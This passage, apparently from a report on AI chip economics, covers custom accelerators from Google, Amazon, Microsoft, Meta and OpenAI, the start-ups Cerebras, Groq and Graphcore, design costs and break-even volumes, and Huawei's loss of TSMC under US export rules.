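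Each new generation of chips adds design costs. *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Google used to release a new accelerator every two years but has now released two in one year, one for training models and one for running them. Each specialised chip should have a higher r, but Google has to pay for two designs and divide its volume between them.

### Google's TPU, from internal project to product

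In 2013 Google's engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double the computing power of its data centres. They designed a chip for the job, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and had it working in the data centres by 2015.

Google's chip was built around a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers. Each one multiplied two numbers, added the result to a running total and passed its data to its neighbours. A number fetched from memory could therefore take part in up to 256 multiplications before the chip had to fetch it again. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* reports that the chip did 29 times as much neural-network work as an ordinary processor, with 80 times the energy efficiency, in published measurements by Google's own engineers.

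The first TPU could only run models. The second, in 2017, could also train them, and Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers the next year. For most of the following years, companies could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud.

That changed quickly as smaller cloud companies began to run TPUs in their own data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that Meta had done the same. Google started a commercial hardware business in July, according to Ghoshal (2026) in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, though it still kept most TPUs for itself. In October Oracle announced that it would rent out TPUs in its cloud from 2027, and OpenAI was reportedly planning to buy some, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

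Google's parent company, Alphabet, has nearly 100 TPU customers, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026). By far the largest is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has committed to more than a million TPUs. Parekh lists the sums in Anthropic's October stock-market filing: $161.2 billion for five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom, $114.5 billion for Google's cloud, and perhaps another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU computing between 2028 and 2031. Together these make up about half of Anthropic's computing commitments, though the cloud contract may include other chips.

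Google has also invested in Anthropic, so these orders are weaker evidence of open-market demand than their size suggests. They are still good evidence that the chips work, because Anthropic competes with Google's own models and could not do so on poor hardware.

Google doesn't publish how many TPUs it makes. Thomas Kurian, the head of its cloud division, said in September that its TPU business was more than twice the size of the next big cloud company's. *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026), which reported his remarks, also gives Morgan Stanley's forecast that direct sales of TPUs will reach $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028. NVIDIA's data-centre business already takes in about as much as the 2028 figure in a single quarter.

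### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon got its chip team by buying Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up, in 2015, reportedly for about $350 million. Before designing AI accelerators, Annapurna made simpler chips. Its Nitro chips took over networking and security work from the main processors in Amazon's servers, and in 2018 it introduced Graviton, a general-purpose processor. Inferentia, an accelerator for running AI models, followed in 2019. Amazon announced Trainium, which can also train them, in 2020.

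By then Annapurna had learned to design chips for Amazon's data centres by working on products that didn't need new AI software. Trainium did need new software, and early customers found the chip hard to use. Anthropic again provided large-scale demand. Amazon agreed in 2023 and 2024 to invest $8 billion in the company, which became Trainium's main user. Claude now runs on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Peake.

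In *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) explain why Trainium suited running models before it suited research. A model already serving customers changes slowly, so engineers have time to tune it for one chip. Researchers try many new designs and need software that supports all of them. Amazon has since made Trainium work with the ordinary version of PyTorch. Chen and Patel liked the result after several weeks of testing, but they ran into bugs and judged the software "nowhere close" to the maturity of NVIDIA's CUDA. They also report that AI coding tools are helping Amazon's engineers catch up quickly.

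By July 2026, Amazon's chip business was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $25 billion a year (Chen, 2026, *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*). This total also includes Graviton and Nitro. For comparison, revenue for AWS, Amazon's whole cloud division, was running at $184 billion a year in the third quarter (Amazon, 2026).

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. That is about 2.25 million a year. He did not say how many were Trainium and how many came from NVIDIA. Even if only a quarter were Trainium, Amazon would pass every finite break-even volume in the table above within a year.

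Jassy said on the October earnings call that Amazon plans to sell Trainium to companies outside its cloud by the end of 2027. He also said that customers had saved more than $2 billion in the quarter by using Trainium and Graviton, but Amazon sets the prices of both its own chips and the alternatives it rents out, so the figure partly reflects its own pricing. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Chen, 2026) links the decision to sell chips to Amazon's capacity at TSMC.

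Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, trace Amazon's plan to sell its chips to December 2025, when it moved its chip unit, Annapurna, out of AWS and gave it separate accounts. A chip unit inside AWS would have had little reason to help a competing cloud. Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, is due in the second half of 2027, and the company expects it to have up to ten times the computing power of Trainium3, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026).

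### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft introduced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in November 2023, eight years after Google began using its TPU. Microsoft ran only a small part of its AI services on the chip. The successor, Maia 200, arrived in January 2026, later than planned.

Meta's experience shows the risk of spending money on chip design. It tested an early in-house chip on a small scale, dropped it, and ordered billions of dollars' worth of NVIDIA GPUs in 2022, according to Reuters. Meta first used its later chips, called MTIA (Meta Training and Inference Accelerator), for the narrower job of choosing which posts and advertisements to show. This was a sensible place to start because Meta does an enormous amount of this work and controls all the software. For its large models, Meta still buys other companies' chips, including Google's TPUs and six gigawatts of AMD accelerators.

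OpenAI announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. Broadcom helped design it, and Telecompaper's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil AI inference chip for large-scale data centres* names the contract manufacturer Celestica as the partner for assembling systems. The chip runs language models but does not train them. OpenAI planned to start installing it by the end of 2026, in quantities that would use gigawatts of power.

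The company says its own AI models helped take Jalapeño from design to production in nine months. Elsewhere in the same announcement, it gives nine months as the time to tape-out, which is more plausible because manufacturing takes months more. Either would be fast for a first chip. If AI tools halved the design cost, the break-even volume would also halve, and more companies could consider a custom chip.

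### Published performance and who measured it

Most performance figures for custom chips come from the companies that designed them. Kurian, for example, said TPUs offered 2.7 times the value for money in training and 80% better value in running models. These figures match the gains Google announced for its eighth-generation TPUs over its seventh, so they are not evidence of how TPUs compare with NVIDIA's chips. In November, Google (2026) published ten results from MLPerf, a set of training tests with common rules, covering both NVIDIA chips and Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU.

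SemiAnalysis' *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026) reported the first outside test of Ironwood. SemiAnalysis later published results for Trainium3. Amazon submitted those results, according to Faisal's *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (2026).

| Chip | Compared with | Published result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ironwood | NVIDIA B200 | Up to 50% more work per dollar | SemiAnalysis |
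| Amazon Trainium3 | NVIDIA GB300 rack | Up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar, but slower to begin an answer | Amazon, on SemiAnalysis' test |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | The newest hardware Microsoft was using in January 2026 | 30% more work per dollar | Microsoft |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Leading accelerators of mid-2026 | "Substantially better" performance per watt | OpenAI |

In the Ironwood test described by 卜 in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌TPU杀入英伟达腹地*, an Ironwood chip produced 9,364 tokens (pieces of text) a second in total and a B200 produced 8,903, with each user receiving 20 tokens a second. Ironwood was only 5% faster, so nearly all of its 50% lead in tokens per dollar came from its cost, which works out at about 30% less per hour. A cut in NVIDIA's prices could erase most of that lead.

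Ironwood's cost advantage shrank when answers had to come faster. At 100 tokens a second per user, a million tokens cost 18.1 cents on Ironwood and 22.2 cents on the B200. If the hourly costs were the same as before, each Ironwood chip did about 14% less work than a B200. With the illustrative prices used earlier, the break-even volume would be about 47,000 chips for the slower service and 63,000 for the faster one. The r in the formula therefore depends on the kind of work, so a buyer has to measure it for its own workloads.

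NVIDIA also won some comparisons. Its chips stayed ahead when they used four-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot process directly. A GB300 rack performed about 30% better per dollar at medium response times when one group of chips processed the user's request and another generated the answer. Ironwood did not yet have software to divide the work this way, and SemiAnalysis expects the gap to close once it does.

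The Trainium3 test replayed 393 real sessions with an AI coding tool. The typical request contained about 142,000 tokens and the typical reply 444. These lengths are realistic for coding agents but very different from those in an ordinary conversation. The 2.28 figure is also a maximum, and EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports a lead of just 4% in one comparison. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) found Trainium3 better per dollar than every other accelerator they had tested except NVIDIA's newest, Vera Rubin. They thank Annapurna's engineers for helping to validate their experiments.

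### Do custom chips increase competition?

Rearranging the break-even formula gives (c + F/N)/r as the highest price NVIDIA could charge before a buyer would do better with its own chip. For a company that needs a million custom chips, with the same illustrative costs as before, that price is $11,000 if the custom chip is as fast as NVIDIA's and $22,000 if it is half as fast. Both are well below the roughly $32,000 that a B200 sells for.

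Buyers seem to benefit from this threat. Parekh recalls that after OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, NVIDIA offered it a new deal, and OpenAI then said it had no plans to use TPUs. Competition has also pushed NVIDIA to improve its software. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) describes NVIDIA engineers working nights and weekends on results to answer Google's.

The threat from custom chips has not yet reduced NVIDIA's gross margin, which rose slightly in the year to October 2026 while their sales grew very fast. The most likely reason is the shortage of manufacturing capacity. A buyer cannot replace all its NVIDIA chips if TSMC lacks the capacity to make replacements, and NVIDIA can sell any chips the buyer leaves to others. Cloud companies also need NVIDIA's chips for customers whose software depends on CUDA. Custom chips should limit NVIDIA's prices much more once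 supply catches up with demand.

Until then, custom chips mostly change who owns the accelerators. They give buyers a second designer, but the manufacturer is still TSMC. Suppose TSMC can package a million accelerators of similar size a year. If 200,000 of them are custom chips instead of NVIDIA's, the world still gets a million. If those custom chips are half as fast as NVIDIA's, total computing power is 10% lower. Microsoft's plan to use Intel's packaging is an exception, because it adds capacity that TSMC does not have.

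Custom chips also move profit to other companies. With the illustrative figures above, a buyer that replaces a $30,000 merchant chip with an equally fast $10,000 custom one saves $20,000, less its share of the design cost, while the design-service firm earns $3,000. Most of the gain goes to the buyer, but the firm's share is large across millions of chips, and Broadcom has few rivals of its size. Broadcom also influences how quickly its customers can grow. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that the company could ship "significantly more" chips but was also considering whether data centres would be ready for them (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*).

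Smaller companies benefit if Google and Amazon pass on their savings, and there is some evidence that Google does. SemiAnalysis calculated Ironwood's lead over the B200 as 50% using an outside customer's costs and 77% using Google's own, so an outside customer pays about 17% more per hour than Google does. Since these costs include electricity and other expenses, the mark-up on the chip itself is higher, but probably far below NVIDIA's.

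Designing an accelerator is still hard for a new company. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could each pay for a failed chip with profits from another business, and each had enough computing work of its own to use a successful one. OpenAI had less profit but also needed a great deal of computing, so none of the five had to persuade an outside customer to place the first order.

Outside customers for TPUs and Trainium face a problem that fabless firms had in the 1980s, when integrated manufacturers sold them spare capacity and took it back during booms. OpenAI and Meta compete with Google in AI models, and Oracle competes with it in cloud computing. If Google runs short of TPUs, it will have to choose between its own services and its competitors' orders. Long contracts, such as Anthropic's five-year leases, offer some protection, but only very large customers are likely to get them.

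## Cerebras, Groq and other start-ups: what it takes to enter

Unlike Google or Amazon, a start-up that designs AI accelerators has no other business to support it. Investors have to fund it for years before it sells anything, and then another company has to place the first large order. Cerebras and Groq, two Californian start-ups that began in 2016, have got further than most. Groq agreed in December 2025 to license its technology to NVIDIA in a deal worth about $20 billion, and Cerebras listed its shares in May 2026.

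### From the first funding to a first chip

A start-up spends most of its early money on engineers, and much of the rest on design software, licensed circuits, masks and wafers. Companies rarely publish these costs separately, so the amounts below are illustrative. They are for one large accelerator on a 5nm process, with four years from the first hire to a chip ready for volume production.

| Item | Illustrative cost |
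|---|---|
| 80 chip engineers for four years, at $300,000 a year each | $96 million |
| 50 software engineers for four years, at the same rate | $60 million |
| Design software | $20 million |
| Licensed circuit blocks | $20 million |
| First set of masks and test wafers | $25 million |
| Second set, after correcting mistakes | $25 million |
| Sample memory, trial packages and testing | $15 million |
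| Total | $261 million |

Most chips need a second attempt. In a 2024 survey for Siemens, which sells design software, only 14% of chip projects got a usable product from their first tape-out. If a second attempt takes six months, this start-up pays about $20 million in wages while it waits, nearly as much as it pays for the new masks. Some mistakes cost less to fix because engineers can change the wiring in the upper layers and reuse the masks for the transistors underneath.

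A customer cannot try the chip without a compiler, the program that translates an AI model into instructions for the hardware. Software engineers start writing it years before the first wafer arrives, using a simulation of the chip. Meanwhile, the company needs samples of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to test, a memory contract signed about a year ahead and a place on a packaging line. Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA's B200 costs $6,400 to make. At that cost, an order for 20,000 chips would tie up another $128 million unless the customer paid in advance.

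Some start-ups have managed with less money than this example suggests. The next table shows how much four of them had raised by the time they introduced their first main chip, according to press reports and the companies themselves.

| Company | Started | First main chip | Process | Raised by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphcore | 2016 | 2018 | 16nm | about $110 million |
| Groq | 2016 | 2019 | 14nm | about $67 million |
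| Cerebras | 2016 | 2019 | 16nm | about $200 million |
| d-Matrix | 2019 | 2024 | 6nm | over $160 million |

For a company with little other income, the money it had raised is an upper limit on what its chip had cost by then, since that money also paid for offices, salespeople and early work on later products. All four companies relied heavily on memory built into the processor, and none of these chips used HBM. The companies therefore avoided designing a difficult circuit and paying for an expensive package, but they had to work around the small amount of memory that fits on a chip.

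### The half-billion-dollar estimate

Articles about the chip industry often say that designing a 5nm chip costs about $540 million. The number comes from International Business Strategies (IBS), the consultancy of Handel Jones, who defended the fabless model against Intel's criticism in 2012. In 2018 IBS estimated design costs of $106 million for a 16nm chip, $298 million for 7nm and $542 million for 5nm. McKinsey and many others reprinted the figures, often without explaining what they covered.

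IBS's estimates include the cost of architecture, licensed circuits, verification, physical layout, prototypes and software, which is the largest item. They describe a complicated chip such as a phone's main processor, which has dozens of different parts that must work together. An accelerator consists largely of one block repeated many times, so engineers have less to design and check. IBS has not published the project data behind its averages.

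By 2020 Jones had lowered his estimates by roughly a quarter from two years earlier, to $217 million for a 7nm design and $416 million for a 5nm one. He put a 3nm design at $590 million. Designs get cheaper as a process matures, because circuits become available to license and engineers learn how to work with the process. Estimates from a process's first years therefore tend to overstate the cost for a company that starts later.

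Groq brought out a 14nm chip after raising about $67 million, well below the $106 million that IBS estimates for a similar process. D-Matrix, whose chip uses TSMC's 6nm process, a variant of 7nm, had raised somewhat less than even the lower estimate for 7nm. The estimates are therefore too high for a simple first accelerator, but far too low for competing with NVIDIA over several generations of chips, because NVIDIA spends billions of dollars on them every quarter.

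### Cerebras: one chip from a whole wafer

A normal fab cuts each wafer into dozens of dies, and the customer then spends heavily on packaging and networks to reconnect them. Cerebras keeps the wafer in one piece. Its current chip, the WSE-3, measures 46,225 square millimetres, 58 times the area of one B200 die, according to Cerebras' *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale. The chip has 900,000 small processor cores and 44 gigabytes of memory.

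Fabs usually leave blank strips between the dies so that a saw can cut the wafer apart. Cerebras and TSMC developed an extra step that runs wires across those strips, so the whole wafer works as one processor.

Defects were the other obstacle, and earlier attempts to sell wafer-sized chips had failed. At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the rate used earlier for Rubin, a chip this size would have about 46 defects on average, and practically none would be perfect. But each core is only about a twentieth of a square millimetre, so if every defect ruined one core, the chip would lose about 46 of its 900,000 cores. Cerebras includes spare cores and connections, finds the faulty ones during testing and routes data around them.

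The memory on the chip is SRAM, which stores each bit in a small circuit of transistors. It is much faster than the DRAM in HBM stacks but takes up far more space per bit. Cerebras gives the WSE-3's memory bandwidth as 21 petabytes a second, almost 1,000 times that of NVIDIA's Rubin.

For example, a chip running a model with 70 billion stored numbers of one byte each has to read all 70 gigabytes for every token. A Rubin GPU can do this about 314 times a second, so with ordinary methods it cannot write more than about 314 tokens a second for a single user. Two Cerebras wafers could hold the model and read it 300,000 times a second. At that rate, the speed is limited by arithmetic and the movement of results between cores rather than by memory. Cerebras claims that its systems answer up to 15 times faster than leading GPU systems.

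The WSE-3 uses no HBM and has no separate dies to join, so Cerebras doesn't need CoWoS packaging for it. Cerebras did have to develop its own ways to power, cool and mount a chip the size of a dinner plate, and it does some of the assembly and testing itself. The chip's 44 gigabytes of memory is also very little for a large model. A model with a trillion one-byte numbers would need at least 23 wafers, compared with four Rubin GPUs, not counting the memory needed for users' text.

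A GPU can read each number in a model once and use it for hundreds of users at the same time, which slows each user's answer but makes it cheaper. Cerebras is strongest where a person or program is waiting for the answer and the customer will pay for speed, as in AI coding. The company describes its product as premium and warns investors that competitors' systems may cost less.

Cerebras needs relatively few wafers. It has agreed to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2028. If each one-wafer system uses about 25 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the deal will require around 30,000 wafers over three years. TSMC shipped nearly 13 million wafers in 2024. TSMC should be able to fit in such a small order easily, but the order's size gives Cerebras little bargaining power.

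TSMC is Cerebras's only foundry and has made no long-term commitment to supply it. Cerebras mostly buys through individual purchase orders, and it warns that larger customers could persuade suppliers to divert its capacity to them. Moving to another foundry would mean developing the wafer-scale process again. The wafer-scale design avoids two of the industry's shortages but makes Cerebras more dependent on TSMC than most chip designers are.

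### Who buys from Cerebras

Cerebras had its first revenue in 2019, three years after it started. Its founders write that their early systems "struggled to find a home". The company sold a few to laboratories and drug companies, but sales rose sharply only in 2023, when G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, began buying whole supercomputers.

| Year | Revenue | Largest customers' share |
|---|---|---|
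| 2022 | $24.6 million | |
| 2023 | $78.7 million | |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | G42, 85% |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), 62%; G42, 24% |

MBZUAI is also in Abu Dhabi, and the accounts list it and G42 as related parties. All other customers together paid Cerebras about $44 million in 2024 and $71 million in 2025, which is respectable growth but too little revenue to sustain a company of its size.

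Cerebras reported a net profit of $237.8 million for 2025, which came from an accounting gain on a financial contract. Excluding that gain and share-based pay, it lost $75.7 million. Its accumulated losses were $905.3 million, but that total also includes accounting items, so it only roughly measures what it cost the company to enter the market over ten years.

OpenAI then became Cerebras' most important customer. In December 2025, the two companies signed a contract they valued at more than $20 billion, about 40 times Cerebras' revenue that year. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest to help it build the necessary capacity. If Cerebras delivers late or its service fails too often, OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract, and Cerebras might have to repay the loan immediately.

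The contract made it much easier to raise money from others. Cerebras had withdrawn an earlier plan to list its shares, according to Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026). Cerebras (2026) announced in June that its second attempt had raised $6.4 billion, 32 times what the company had raised by the time it showed its first chip.

Cerebras needs so much capital partly because it increasingly rents out its systems instead of selling them. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million, while hardware sales fell to $68.9 million from $96.8 million a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Running models for customers removes one obstacle for a newcomer, because customers who send in text and get text back do not have to adapt software to an unfamiliar chip. But the newcomer has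 to buy the chips and lease data centres before its customers pay. Cerebras says its leases are often longer than its customers' contracts and hard to end early.

Cerebras has also given customers warrants, which are rights to buy its shares at a set price. Amazon can earn warrants for up to 2.7 million shares at $100 each if it buys enough from Cerebras. At the initial public offering price of $185, these would have been worth about $229 million. In the third quarter Cerebras deducted $36.4 million from its revenue for such warrants, an average discount of about 15%. A start-up without valuable shares could not offer a discount this way.

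Cerebras has become less dependent on Abu Dhabi. It signed Microsoft as a customer in the autumn and ended the third quarter with $26 billion of unfilled orders, according to *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026). But if most of the OpenAI contract is still to come, it makes up about three-quarters of those orders. OpenAI also accounted for 34% of third-quarter revenue, according to *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras (NASDAQ* (Prior, 2026). On 4 December, Cerebras' shares fell by almost 18%, to $105.36, after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's sales were nearly 20% below target.

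Three days earlier, NVIDIA (2026) and Cerebras had announced that they would combine their systems. NVIDIA's racks will process the user's request, which takes heavy arithmetic, and Cerebras' wafers will generate the answer, which depends on fast memory. AMD (2026) had announced a similar arrangement with Cerebras in July. Prior suggests that NVIDIA would rather keep half of this work than lose all of it. The partnership makes up for the wafer's small memory, but NVIDIA's racks need HBM and CoWoS packaging, so the combined product is exposed to shortages that don't affect the wafer alone.

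### Groq: many small memories on an old process

Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, had worked on Google's first TPU. Groq's first chip also kept a model's numbers in SRAM, but it was a die of ordinary size with only 230 megabytes of memory, which it could read at 80 terabytes a second. GlobalFoundries made it on a 14nm process that was behind the leading edge when the chip appeared in 2019. Groq therefore did not depend on TSMC or the HBM makers.

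Groq's chip had little circuitry for scheduling operations as it ran. The compiler instead planned every step in advance, down to the clock cycle in which each number would move. Hundreds of chips could then pass data along like stations on an assembly line, without checking whether the next one was ready. The method suits language models because they repeat the same steps for every token.

Holding the 70-gigabyte model from the earlier example would take at least 305 such chips. Groq used 576 in early 2024 to run the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model. The system answered much faster than most GPU services. Each chip was cheap because it was made with an old process, but it had so little memory that a newer model with a trillion parameters would have needed thousands of them.

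Forbes reported that Groq lost $88 million in 2023 on revenue of $3.4 million. It began renting out its chips over the internet early in 2024, and their speed attracted many software developers. In September 2025 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $6.9 billion. It was still using its 2019 chip, and had chosen Samsung's 4nm process for a successor.

On 24 December 2025 Groq announced the agreement with NVIDIA. DIGITIMES's *Nvidia-Groq US$20 billion acquisition* (2026) describes it as a non-exclusive licence to Groq's technology, with key staff, including Ross and Groq's president, moving to NVIDIA. Groq remained legally independent and kept its cloud business, and its finance chief became chief executive. NVIDIA did not publish full terms at the time. Axios reported that about 90% of Groq's staff would move and that shareholders would receive payments based on the $20 billion value,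 with about 85% paid immediately and the rest during 2026.

"Non-exclusive" means Groq may license the same technology to others. But another chip company would get the designs without most of the engineers who understood them, so the right is worth much less than it appears. An analyst at the investment firm Bernstein wrote that the structure might "keep the fiction of competition alive". A licence is less likely than a takeover to trigger a full merger review, though neither company gave that as a reason.

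NVIDIA turned the technology into a product quickly. In March 2026 it presented the Groq 3 chip, which has about 500 megabytes of SRAM. The LPX rack, which holds 256 of these chips, entered full production in August (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production*). Eight months is too short to design a chip and put it into volume production, so Groq's engineers must have done much of the work before they moved. NVIDIA contributed a sales force, a rack design and GPUs to work beside the chip.

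In June, *Groq's $650M raise rebuilds it after Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) reported that what remained of Groq had raised $650 million to rebuild itself as a cloud company. In August it joined NVIDIA's programme for approved cloud companies, according to *Круг замкнулся* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews. Groq now plans to install NVIDIA's LPX racks, which would make it a customer for chips based on its own invention.

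Some of Groq's former engineers have sued its board. They allege that the directors handed NVIDIA the chip and the team behind it and kept billions of dollars from other shareholders (Downing, 2026, *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal*). These are only allegations, but they show how such a deal can divide people who would all have been paid through an ordinary sale.

The deal probably made it easier for other chip start-ups to find investors. Groq's backers received almost three times the company's September valuation, although it had never sold accelerators on a large scale. Buyers of accelerators gained a new product but lost an independent supplier to NVIDIA, which already sold most of the accelerators on the market. If start-ups can expect such offers whenever their chips work well, investors will keep funding new designs, but NVIDIA's position will hardly change.

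### Graphcore, and the importance of the first large customer

Graphcore, based in Bristol, England, started in the same year as Cerebras and Groq and had a similar idea. Its second chip, made by TSMC at 7nm in 2020, had 900 megabytes of SRAM spread among 1,472 cores. Microsoft invested in the company and offered its chips to cloud customers, and at the end of 2020 investors valued it at almost $2.8 billion.

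Large orders did not follow. In 2022 Graphcore had revenue of $2.7 million, lost about $205 million and cut its staff by around a fifth. The Japanese investor SoftBank bought it in July 2024. The companies did not disclose the price, but press reports estimated it at a little over $600 million, less than the roughly $700 million investors had put in.

Cerebras, Groq and Graphcore all had working chips but little market for them. Cerebras had revenue of only $24.6 million in 2022, and Groq had less than that in 2023. Cerebras and Groq survived long enough to benefit from the demand for fast answers that followed ChatGPT, and in 2023 Cerebras also found a customer, G42, that was willing to buy whole supercomputers. Graphcore's chips had weaknesses, including software that researchers found unfamiliar, but with one buyer of G42's size the company could probably have paid for another generation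 of chips.

D-Matrix, another Californian start-up, is trying a cheaper version of the same approach. It concentrates on running models and combines 2 gigabytes of SRAM on each card with up to 256 gigabytes of the low-power memory found in phones. The slower memory is easier to buy than HBM and holds models that would not fit in SRAM, but much of the speed is lost. TSMC makes the chips on its 6nm process. Investors put in another $275 million in November 2025, at a valuation of $2 billion. D-Matrix has yet to announce a customer on the scale of G42 or OpenAI.

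### Do AI tools make entry easier?

In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (April 2026), the NVIDIA researcher Sankaralingam argues that AI can do much of the work of deciding how a chip should be organised. A large company seriously considers perhaps 50 to 100 architectures for each generation of chip. Sankaralingam proposes a system in which language models suggest thousands of designs a week and simulations test them. Early results in the paper suggest that this could shorten the architecture stage from more than ten months to a few weeks.

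One experiment gave the system problems from published research with the solutions removed. Of 165 runs, 95% produced a workable mechanism. About a third of the runs arrived at the published solution, and nearly two-thirds found a valid alternative. This is impressive, but people had already identified and stated the problems, and Sankaralingam considers doing that the scarcer skill. A model could also have seen some of the papers during training. Turning a workable mechanism into a finished layout would still take much more work.

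If AI tools halved the number of engineers in the illustrative budget and shortened development from four years to three, the cost would fall from $261 million to about $164 million, and many more teams could try. This is plausible, since OpenAI says its models helped it and Broadcom reach tape-out in nine months. But masks would cost as much as before, and wafers would still take months to make. Faster design also wouldn't bring in a first large customer, which Cerebras took seven years to find.

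Established companies can use the same tools, and Sankaralingam's proposal would suit them particularly well. The system is meant to learn from chips already running in data centres, and Sankaralingam expects it to work much better with a company's private design knowledge. NVIDIA has far more chips in data centres and far more design knowledge than any start-up. Cheaper design would probably help more start-ups release a first chip and let NVIDIA release more kinds of chip each year.

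Sankaralingam's history of the industry is more encouraging for newcomers. Chip companies kept selling one kind of chip for both reading requests and writing answers, although the two tasks need different hardware and separate chips could handle 1.8 to 2.5 times as much work. Groq and Cerebras built chips suited to writing answers years before NVIDIA sold one. Large companies can overlook a good idea for a long time, even if they later buy or copy it.

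A start-up that depends on SRAM gives up little memory by using an older process, and it gets cheaper masks and a wider choice of foundries. SRAM has almost stopped shrinking, and the memory cell in TSMC's main 3nm process is no smaller than in its 5nm process. The SRAM on Cerebras' chip grew from 18 gigabytes at 16nm to 40 at 7nm, but only to 44 at 5nm. Arithmetic circuits, however, still use less energy with each new process, so a data centre with a fixed power supply can do less work with chips made on an older one. That gave Groq a good reason to choose 4nm for its next chip.

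Cheaper software development may help newcomers the most, because software is the largest item in IBS's estimates and the main reason many buyers stay with NVIDIA. AI coding tools can already write and test some of the code a new chip needs. They are most useful to a company that runs a few popular models as a service, since its engineers can tune each model and customers never deal with the chip. Groq and Cerebras found many of their users by offering such services. But a start-up that sells a service has to own or lease the computers, and Cerebras has had to raise many times what its first chip cost to do so.

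## Huawei and SMIC: designing without access to TSMC

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, used to be one of TSMC's largest customers. Its chip design division, HiSilicon, owned no fab. TSMC reported that 14% of its 2019 revenue came from a customer that analysts take to be Huawei. In August 2019 Huawei introduced an AI accelerator, the Ascend 910, which TSMC made on a 7nm process. It was rated at 256 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about twice as many as NVIDIA's V100, then the best data-centre GPU on sale. In September 2020 TSMC stopped supplying Huawei because of a change in American law.

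### The rule of May 2020

In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, and American companies then needed a licence to supply it. Foundries abroad could often keep supplying Huawei without one. According to the law firm Paul Hastings, Huawei's chips contained too little American material to count as American goods, and an existing rule on foreign products made with American technology did not cover them.

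In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, rewrote that rule. The new version required a foundry anywhere in the world to get an American licence before sending Huawei a chip of Huawei's own design if the fab used certain American equipment, or equipment based on American technology. Skadden (2020), another law firm, said this part of the rule was directed "squarely at non-U.S. foundries" such as TSMC. The agency said it would normally refuse licences. Foundries had until 14 September to deliver chips already in production, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products* (2020). Huawei could still have bought other designers' standard chips, but in August the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020)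 extended the rule to those as well.

The United States could enforce the rule even though neither Huawei nor TSMC is American and the chips never had to pass through the country. Every advanced fab depends on machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all American companies, and the machines need spare parts and servicing. TSMC also earned about 60% of its revenue from North American customers, so it had too much to lose by defying the rule. Samsung, the only other foundry with a comparable process, used the same machines.

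TSMC replaced Huawei's orders so quickly that its revenue rose 31% in dollars in 2020. A foundry with hundreds of customers can survive losing a very large one, but a fabless firm that loses its foundry has nothing to sell once its stock runs out. Owning a fab would have only partly protected Huawei, which could have kept its installed machines running for a while but would have had trouble getting parts and newer machines.

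### A 7nm process without EUV

Huawei turned to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, which was also under restrictions. The United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship EUV lithography machines to China. SMIC therefore uses older machines whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV.

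In one exposure, the older machines can print lines about 76 to 80 nanometres apart, but a 7nm chip needs some of its wires about 40 nanometres apart. Engineers can divide the pattern among several masks and expose the wafer once for each. They can also print a set of lines, coat the sides of each line and then remove the line itself, leaving two thin walls in its place. Repeating these steps gives four. TSMC showed that 7nm chips could be made without EUV in 2018, but it soon adopted EUV, while SMIC has had to extend the older methods to denser chips. SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre by Epoch AI's figures, half the density of the TSMC process used for NVIDIA's Rubin.

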